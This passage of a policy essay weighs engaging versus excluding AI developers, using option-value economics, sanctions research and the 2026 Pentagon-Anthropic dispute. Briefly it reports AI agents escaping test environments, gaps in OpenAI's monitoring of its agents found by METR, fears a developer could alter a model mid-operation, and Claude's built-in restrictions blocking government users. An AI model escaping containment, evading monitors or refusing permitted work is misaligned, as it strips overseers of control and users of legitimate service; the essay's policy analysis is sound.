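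Foreign customers lost access, so a hospital in Europe could have picked the developer with the best safety grade, signed a careful contract and still lost the model overnight. Switching to another American company would have helped only a little, since the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

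Policy towards foreign developers has been just as changeable. Washington has alternately tightened and relaxed its controls on chip sales to China, so Chinese leaders have little reason to expect that any particular American promise will still hold in two years.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Governments will probably take more control of AI as it becomes more powerful, in which case the character of the government may matter more than that of the company. Most American supporters of engagement conclude that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, because the Communist Party could use AI to watch its citizens, enforce loyalty and make its rule permanent.

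Some people who worry mainly about losing control of AI are less sure. They argue that a party so determined to keep power has a strong reason to stop a system that might escape its control, and that it is used to intervening in companies. China has also sometimes put other goals ahead of speed, for example by discouraging purchases of American chips. The institute's reviewers gave Chinese developers credit for China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. But they criticised Z.ai for relying entirely on the government to plan for extreme risks, which one reviewer called "complete passivity".

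This argument's main weakness is that the leadership can act only on what it knows. An official who discovers a dangerous system may hide it to avoid blame, and an employee who warns the public may be punished. Publicity forced American developers to respond after the Hugging Face attack, and a Chinese developer might face much less publicity.

A government that can make a rule and keep it for ten years is better placed to prevent loss of control of AI than one that changes course within a month. But the same durability increases the risk of permanent dictatorship. American voters can replace an administration that misuses AI, as long as elections still work, whereas Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove the Communist Party. Someone who mainly fears dictatorship therefore has good reason to prefer an unstable American government to a stable Chinese one. The choice is much less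 clear for someone who mainly fears loss of control.

### Frontier computing in the Gulf

American developers looking for places to build data centres face a similar choice in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries have plenty of energy and capital, and their rulers can expect to stay in power through several American presidencies. Supporters of building there argue that the Gulf states will buy Chinese technology if American companies refuse. Opponents reply that rulers' long tenure is not reassuring if they are authoritarian, and that advanced chips or model parameters could leak from the region to China.

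American policy on selling AI chips to the Gulf moved from restriction toward approval during 2025. In January the Biden administration, which already restricted chip sales to the Middle East, announced worldwide limits that would have capped sales to the Gulf. The Trump administration dropped those limits in May, and President Trump announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi during a visit the same week. OpenAI planned a one-gigawatt project there called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

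Data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the Emirates and damaged another site in Bahrain. A developer that trains its models in the Gulf needs the US government to keep granting licences and its host government to keep its security promises, and a third government can still destroy the chips even if both do.

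## Which choices can be reversed

A government can take a chance on engaging an unstable developer if it can withdraw when the developer changes for the worse. It can also exclude a developer it isn't sure about if it can readmit that developer later. In the 1970s, economists working mostly on forests worked out the value of being able to reverse a decision.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when it makes sense to develop wild land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The forest can't be recovered once the road is built, but a planner who waits can still build later, knowing more about what the forest is worth.

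Let B be the future benefit of building and P the future benefit of preserving, both uncertain today. Someone who decides now, using averages, can expect the better of the two averages, max(E[B], E[P]). Someone who waits until the facts are in can pick the better course in each case, and so can expect E[max(B, P)]. The option value is the difference:

E[max(B, P)] − max(E[B], E[P])

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that option value is never negative. Intuitively, someone who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Henry showed that planners who work from averages make irreversible decisions too often even if they are indifferent to risk, and Fisher acknowledges that he has worked from averages himself.

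The OECD explains that option value requires uncertainty, a choice that is hard to undo, and a chance to learn more. Even then, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that a large enough benefit can justify making an irreversible choice at once. The case for waiting is also less certain when people choose an amount instead of all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails for people who strongly prefer to keep their benefits steady over time.

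### An invented example

Suppose a government is considering a contract with a developer that has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad. Engaging a good developer throughout is worth +10, and engaging a bad one throughout is worth −20. The government finds out which it has after a first period that carries a fifth of the value. If it can't leave, engagement is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

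Leaving a bad developer after the first period avoids four-fifths of the harm, or 16. If an attempt to leave succeeds with probability p, engagement is worth

−2 + 0.4 × 16 × p = −2 + 6.4p.

Excluding the developer for good is worth 0, so engagement is better once p exceeds about 0.31.

But the government may be able to reverse an exclusion too. Suppose it has a 50% chance of learning the developer's type from outside, and if it learns the developer is good, it readmits them and gains the remaining value of 8. Exclusion is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 8 = 2.4, and engagement is better only if p exceeds about 0.69.

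| Course | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Engage, with no exit | −2 |
| Exclude for good | 0 |
| Engage, with an exit that works half the time | 1.2 |
| Exclude, with a 50% chance of learning the type and readmitting a good developer | 2.4 |
| Engage, with an exit that always works | 4.4 |

The first period of engagement loses 0.4 on average, which the government accepts in order to learn what the developer is like. If it could always learn this from outside, exclusion followed by readmission would be worth 4.8, more than engagement with a perfect exit. The choice therefore depends on how much the government can learn from outside as well as on how easily it can leave.

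The example makes engagement look better by spreading a bad developer's harm evenly over time. If the whole −20 came in the first period, engagement would be worth −2 no matter how good the exit was. The example also assumes that exclusion has no effect on who leads the race. Such an effect might raise or lower the value of exclusion.

### Six choices compared

| Choice | What undoing it takes | How long it takes |
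|---|---|---|
| Signing a procurement contract | Another supplier, rebuilt software and new security approval | Months, sometimes more than a year |
| Buying an equity stake | A buyer for the shares | A day for most outside holders of a listed company, though the developer keeps the money |
| Transferring capabilities | Nothing can undo it, but the capability goes out of date | Months to years |
| Publishing weights | Nothing can undo it | Never |
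| Pushing a developer off the frontier | Capital, chips and researchers | Probably years |
| Breaking off a working relationship | Agreement from both sides | Weeks if the dispute is narrow, otherwise unknown |

**Procurement.** The best-documented exit is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 27 February 2026 with a six-month deadline. The department finished in early October, more than a month late, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Buying a different model was easier than adapting the software that used Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Palantir, which runs the military's main intelligence platform, had to rebuild parts of its software around another model. One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for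 military use could take 12 to 18 months.

The buyer's own approval process accounted for some of that time. After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon cut the time it took to admit new AI suppliers to its classified networks from 18 months or more to less than three months, according to companies quoted in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. A customer can also make its exclusions easier to reverse. In March, contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

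**Equity.** Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so outside investors can buy and sell them on the same day. Investors in SpaceX, which owns xAI, have been able to do the same since June. Insiders have to wait longer. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their locked-up shares at once, while its seven co-founders can't sell most of theirs for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

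An investor who loses faith in a developer can sell its shares and stop sharing in the developer's profits and losses, but selling doesn't take capital back from the developer. In its public offering, Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and it keeps the proceeds whatever the buyers do next. Existing holders sold another 24 million shares, which brought the company nothing, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains.

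Heavy selling might still hurt Anthropic. Its prospectus warns that insider sales, or even the expectation of them, could lower the share price and make it harder to raise money, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Refusing to invest is easier to reverse, since the investor can buy shares later at the market price.

**Transferred capabilities.** A developer that catches a rival distilling its model can close the rival's account, but it can't remove what the rival's model has already learned. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls, but these can only prevent future cases. Similarly, a country that has sold chips can only refuse to sell more. If it rents out computing power instead, it can cut off a customer at once.

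Transferred capabilities lose value as the frontier advances, but how fast depends on how they are used. A year-old model competes poorly in the market, but it may still help someone hack a hospital that runs outdated software.

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest choice in AI to reverse. A developer that withholds them can still publish later, but it can't recall the copies once they are out. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez, who support open science, concede that there is currently no way to enforce safeguards on an open model after a broad release. This matters more now that open models trail the frontier by only months. Any threat of exclusion therefore has to come before the developer publishes. Exclusion after that may hold back the developer's next model, but it does nothing about the one people already have.

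The same permanence protects users. A hospital running an open model on its own computers can't lose it overnight, the way Fable 5's customers lost access to that model in June.

Supporters of open weights also fear that if a few companies control AI, nobody will be able to take that control away from them. Asawa and Gonzalez take this seriously and want public-interest institutions that would give trusted researchers secure access to closed models. Giving access is a more reversible way to share knowledge than publishing the models, though they complain that the companies currently decide whose access to revoke. Option value favours waiting a few months to test a model before publishing it, because so short a delay would do little to entrench the leading companies, but it doesn't settle whether models should be open.

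The record gives some reason to think a developer could regain a lost place at the frontier. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and has one of the strongest public models today, and xAI was building frontier systems within three years of its founding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says the industry's leader changes every month and perhaps every week, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That is probably an exaggeration, and it describes companies that already have chips, money and staff. A developer that had lost all three would need much more than one government reversing its decision.

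Recovery may also get harder over time. If leading developers can use their models to speed up their own research, a developer that falls six months behind could be further behind a year later. An exclusion that was reversible in 2023 might not be in 2027, and outsiders may not be able to tell when that changed.

**A broken relationship can be slow to repair.** Washington's June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but the Pentagon's ban has lasted much longer. President Trump said in April that Anthropic was "shaping up", but the Pentagon reaffirmed the ban in September even though the administration was divided (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The ban was still in force in mid-November, and Anthropic was contesting the latest court ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

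The June dispute was about security risks that Anthropic could address. The Pentagon dispute is about who decides how the military may use a model, and neither side can end it without giving up something it cares about. Anyone who wants to be able to reverse an exclusion should therefore say at the start what the developer must do to have it lifted.

### Is engagement easier to reverse?

Supporters of engagement can make a good case that it is easier to reverse than exclusion. A customer can end a contract within months, and a shareholder can often sell in a day. A developer driven from the frontier by exclusion might need years to return, and might come back without its safety researchers. For someone who doesn't know whether a developer is good or bad, engaging first and leaving later seems to keep more options open.

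Engagement may also be the only way to learn the relevant facts. Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning*. In their example, an oil company can't know whether there is enough oil off the California coast until it drills exploratory wells. If only acting reveals the facts, the case for some action becomes stronger. Engagement similarly let METR's reviewers see examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report.

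However, the oil company doesn't have to build the whole oilfield to find out. Fisher and Hanemann argue that the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to get the information, and that separate research often provides it without any development. Likewise, the need to learn about an AI developer justifies only as much engagement as the learning requires. A government could start with a small contract, or send in evaluators while refusing to buy anything.

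Some forms of engagement also have permanent effects. Withdrawing doesn't recover money already spent on a training run or chips already shipped abroad. The claim that engagement is easier to reverse is convincing for customers, less convincing for investors, and mostly wrong for anyone who hands over capabilities.

### When dependence makes leaving harder

Critics of engagement reply that even a customer finds it harder to leave as time passes. At the Pentagon, Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks. Staff used it to write software and built agents to sift large amounts of data, which they would lose if they switched. Some delayed switching because they were still using Claude to automate new tasks. One official said that people were doing some of Claude's old work by hand in Excel. The removal order allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative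 exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

In the invented example, p would fall with each task that the government handed over. A late discovery makes this worse. Suppose the government learns whether the developer is good or bad only after half the value has passed, instead of a fifth. Leaving a bad developer then avoids a harm of 10, so engagement is worth −2 + 4p, and p must exceed 0.5 for engagement to beat permanent exclusion. Readmitting a good developer is worth less too, which lowers the value of reversible exclusion to 1.5, but p must now exceed 0.875 for engagement to beat it. If a government learns slowly while its dependence grows, engagement requires a higher p while p is falling.

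But the Pentagon did leave. Leaving took a little over seven months, while the Pentagon was using Claude in operations against Iran and many of its staff thought the alternatives were inferior. So dependence did not make exit impossible, even for one of the most dependent customers in the world. However, the Pentagon could turn to several other companies with models near the frontier. If one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, its customers would find it much harder to leave.

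Michael has called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company makes it. By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including xAI's owner. Having several suppliers makes each one easier to drop, but it can also mean engaging a developer with an F for safety to avoid depending on one with a C+. A buyer who cares about safety should count that as a drawback. The buyer could reduce it by keeping only suppliers that meet a minimum standard, provided enough remain.

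Widespread dependence limits governments as well as customers. Asawa and Gonzalez worry about products that depend on the decisions, outages and access rules of a few developers. If thousands of businesses can't work without one developer's model, a regulator that blocks it will cause serious damage on the first day and face pressure to give way before the developer has fixed anything.

### Radical optionality

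In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI apply similar reasoning to governments. They want democratic governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals include reporting rules, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft and hiring many more experts.

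Winter and Bullock are cautious about legislation because laws are hard to undo. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistaken law might stay in force for years. Their example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency that can update them.

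The essay is about government capacity and doesn't recommend engaging or excluding any particular developer, but its measures would make either choice easier to reverse. A government would learn from reporting rules and whistleblowers about developers it has no contracts with, which would make it easier to readmit a good one. Officials who understand the models can also replace a bad supplier faster. Security matters too because, as Winter and Bullock point out, a developer can delay releasing a dangerous model only if nobody has already stolen the weights.

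Waiting to regulate keeps the government's options open, but developers close some of them in the meantime, a drawback the essay underrates. If a company publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons, no later law can retrieve it. A rule requiring tests before publication might be clumsy, but Congress could amend it. Winter and Bullock accept that regulation may become necessary once the danger is clear, and they warn that building the capacity for it takes years. Those two points are hard to reconcile when AI is speeding up its own development.

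They are also wary of giving officials too much discretion. They think the government appears to have abused emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, but that officials might need those powers in a real emergency. A government that can exclude a dangerous developer overnight can also exclude a careful one. Fast appeals would limit the damage from such a mistake, because a developer that wins after a year in court may have already lost customers who rebuilt their systems around another company's model.

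## How much leverage engagement and exclusion give

A government that can easily drop a developer may still be unable to change how the developer behaves. Leverage depends on whether the developer needs what the other party offers, can't easily get it elsewhere, and believes the other party will withdraw it.

Suppose a contract is worth V to a developer, which could replace a share r of that value by selling to someone else. The developer expects to lose the contract with probability q if it refuses the buyer's safety terms, and with probability k even if it accepts them. Accepting is worthwhile only if the terms cost the developer less than

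(q − k) × (1 − r) × V.

Losing a hypothetical $100 million contract would cost a developer $20 million if it could replace 80% of the contract's value. If the developer sees a 50% chance of losing the contract by refusing the buyer's terms and no chance of losing it by accepting, it will spend up to $10 million to meet them. If it sees a 30% chance of losing the contract even after accepting, it will spend only up to $4 million. A buyer therefore has less leverage if it also punishes developers that comply.

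### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). An organisation has more reason to listen to people who could leave. But when leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries. The railway didn't improve, because the government covered its losses and the customers most likely to complain had gone.

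Hirschman also noticed that if every firm in an industry has the same fault, unhappy customers may move from one to another. Each firm loses some customers and gains others, so none has much reason to change. Someone who leaves OpenAI for Google over the risk of losing control of AI may be in this position, since neither company has an explicit strategy for that risk.

### How often economic sanctions work

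Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott collected 115 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 1990 for the second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target country did what the sanctioning side wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. Forty cases, about a third, met that threshold.

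In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. He concluded that military force had settled 18 of them, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six weren't economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. His count lowers the success rate to about 4%. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without being its only cause. Her standard is more useful to someone choosing an AI supplier, because a threat may be worth making even if it only adds to other pressure.

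A 2007 edition covered 204 sanctions episodes and again found that about a third succeeded. The rate was about half when the sanctioning country wanted a modest policy change, and between a fifth and a third for larger aims. Sanctions also worked better against friendly countries with close trading ties than against adversaries, presumably because friends had more to lose. This suggests that those deciding whether to engage or exclude a developer should ask for specific, modest changes, and that a developer's regular partners have more influence over it than strangers do.

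### Divesting from polluters, or voting

Making capital more expensive for a polluter can make it dirtier. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measured how the environmental impact of more than 3,000 large companies changed when their cost of capital changed. They called the fifth of companies with the lowest emissions per dollar of revenue "green" and the fifth with the highest "brown".

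Cheaper capital barely changed the green firms, which had few emissions left to cut, but more expensive capital made brown firms considerably more polluting. A company short of cash may keep its old plant running and postpone cleaner equipment that takes years to pay for itself. Hartzmark and Shue (2023) pointed out in an earlier version that a 1% change in a brown firm's emissions outweighs a 100% change at a typical green firm. They think investors should reward brown firms for small improvements instead of shunning them.

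The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared divestment and boycotts with shareholder voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Their model favours voting if most investors care even slightly about other people. Suppose a company could spend $1 million to prevent $3 million of harm to outsiders. A shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of the company would pay $100 of the cost, while everyone else together would be about $2 million better off. If she gives other people's welfare 1% of the weight she gives her own, their gain is worth about $20,000 to her, so she votes for the change. If she sells her shares instead, someone who cares less can buy them.

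In the model, exit brings about the best outcome only if everyone cares significantly about others. If most investors are purely selfish, exit does more good than voting, though neither generally achieves the best outcome.

These results don't carry over neatly to AI developers:

- **Control.** Outside shareholders often can't outvote the people in charge. Musk controls xAI, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board.
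- **Measurement.** Shareholders can compare a company's emissions from year to year, but nobody can measure the chance that a developer will lose control of a model. Shareholders who want to reduce the danger may not know which way to vote.
- **Capital.** Expensive capital could lead a developer to cut its safety testing, as it leads polluters to postpone cleaner equipment. But it would also limit the size of the models the developer can train, which may reduce the danger.
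- **Replacement.** A sanctioned country doesn't usually lose its place to a worse one, whereas a weakened developer might.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 is an example of a very large buyer using all its leverage against a frontier developer. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on AI, but a buyer who wanted better safety tests would have to rely on the same kind of pressure.

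The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not technically enforce these limits, because it couldn't see the military's prompts or alter a model after delivery.

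In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

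Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though using the act would imply that it was essential.

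Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that the government had previously used the label only for companies associated with foreign adversaries.

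Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, made the formal case for the label in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close".

### What rivals accepted

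OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). One was SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Pentagon had therefore excluded Anthropic, the developer with the best safety grade, because it kept its restrictions, and had admitted xAI, which had an F.

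The rivals may have kept some restrictions too. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legal experts quoted in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* question how much such promises mean without explicit exceptions in the contract. Amodei called most of OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Records that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

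If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The dispute may have been more about who had final authority over the uses than about the uses themselves. Michael told the California court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission, in real time, whenever it needed an exception.

### Two courts disagree

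Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had by then conceded that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

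The appeals court in Washington has sided with the government so far. In April it refused to suspend the label. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one, under a 2018 law.

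The appeals court majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

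On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

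In the meantime, the label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. It doesn't apply to the rest of the government.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a military can't easily plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This concern gave the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

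### Why the pressure failed

By December Anthropic still hadn't accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon's threat was believable, but Anthropic didn't need the contract enough to give in. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic's public offering in November raised about $79 billion from new shares.

The wider ban was much more dangerous to Anthropic and gave the Pentagon its greatest leverage. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred worried business customers had contacted it. But within a month, Lin's injunction suspended the ban on unrelated business, which the court found the Pentagon had no right to impose.

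The government told the court it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that the company couldn't have escaped punishment just by accepting the terms. If so, k in the formula was high, and Anthropic had little to gain by giving in.

Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. After it announced Mythos in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Trump then called a deal with the company "possible".

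But Anthropic's refusal didn't change the Pentagon's policy. Hegseth had told the company he had many other suppliers, and the contracts in May proved him right. By September Michael was telling reporters that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, according to Vincent. Michael had an obvious reason to praise the replacements, but the Pentagon did replace Claude.

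The exclusion may have more influence on other companies than on the excluded one. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A developer that hopes for military contracts now has a reason not to set limits, or at least not to defend them in public.

### The Grok blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children, and Malaysia did the same the next day. On 14 January X, the social network through which most people use Grok, said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

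The two countries probably couldn't have forced this change alone. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general both opened investigations the same week. But the blocks had advantages that the Pentagon's ban lacked, because the two governments objected to something specific that X could easily fix, and they lifted the blocks when X made promises.

The blocks didn't make xAI a careful developer. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the changes could still get it to sexualise pictures of people, even when they told it those people had not consented. xAI still got an F for current harms in the AI Safety Index. Like economic sanctions, the pressure was better suited to winning a modest concession than to changing behaviour generally.

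### Customer boycotts

A few dozen young American activists launched a campaign called QuitGPT in late January 2026. They objected to OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration, including the $12.5 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each donated to a pro-Trump political fund. By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*.

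OpenAI's Pentagon deal gave the campaign far more support. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million participants, but this included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or posted about the boycott (KTVU, 2026, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). Even if they had all left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose by 3% on the Monday after the deal.

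OpenAI did make one concession within days, when Altman announced additions to the contract that would explicitly rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. Customers don't deserve all the credit, because journalists, legal experts and OpenAI's own employees were also criticising the deal. But the boycott was a visible sign of the criticism while OpenAI could still amend the contract.

Because customers can leave easily, a developer may not notice why they left. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that in card data covering 174 million consumers, the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year. When so many people cancel for ordinary reasons, a protest has to be large, sudden and well publicised to stand out. Consumers who see chatbots as interchangeable may also return as soon as a new model impresses them.

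### What the European Commission can withhold

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

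Losing market access is probably the stronger threat, since a developer can't replace about 450 million potential customers by finding another buyer. But the Commission would also hurt European businesses by withdrawing a model they rely on. The EU has moved to weaken and delay parts of its AI law, so developers have some reason to doubt that the Commission would withdraw one.

EU law seems to have had some influence before the Commission could enforce it. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice but rejected the rest, while Meta refused to sign. The next month, as the EU's legal duties took effect, xAI published the safety framework that reviewers were still assessing a year later. xAI had already published a draft in February, so EU law was at most one of its reasons for publishing the framework.

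The Commission hasn't yet shown how it will use its new powers. In early December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. If it does, the companies with the two best safety grades would be among the first to face its enforcement. Investigating them could still be useful, because their models are among the most capable, but it won't give careless developers much reason to improve unless the Commission also pursues them.

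Washington has obtained some promises with deadlines without any comparable legal power. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six companies that had signed Trump's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also said they would aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. The companies want good relations with the administration, which controls contracts and can restrict their models, so even a voluntary request has some force, although the companies choose the auditor themselves.

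### Outside testers and dismissed staff at OpenAI

In October 2026 METR published results from outside tests of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The testers found gaps, and OpenAI afterwards monitored more of its internal training and testing. OpenAI had its own reasons to do this, because its monitoring had been slow to detect the Hugging Face attack. But the testers could show OpenAI specific weaknesses, which a boycott or a lost contract could not have done.

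METR contributed expertise and credibility. It had no contract to cancel, and could only report what it found or decline to help again. This kind of engagement works best when a developer wants to fix a problem but doesn't know enough about it. It helps much less when the developer already knows about the problem but considers the solution too expensive.

The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how it was done. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages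 about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company is entitled to protect sensitive information, and it may have evidence it hasn't published. But outside testers depend on employees who know where to look and feel free to talk. If staff think talking frankly with METR could get them fired, METR will learn less even if OpenAI gives it the same formal access. Anthropic's agreement with METR permits employees to share confidential information, which at least reduces their uncertainty about whether they can talk freely.

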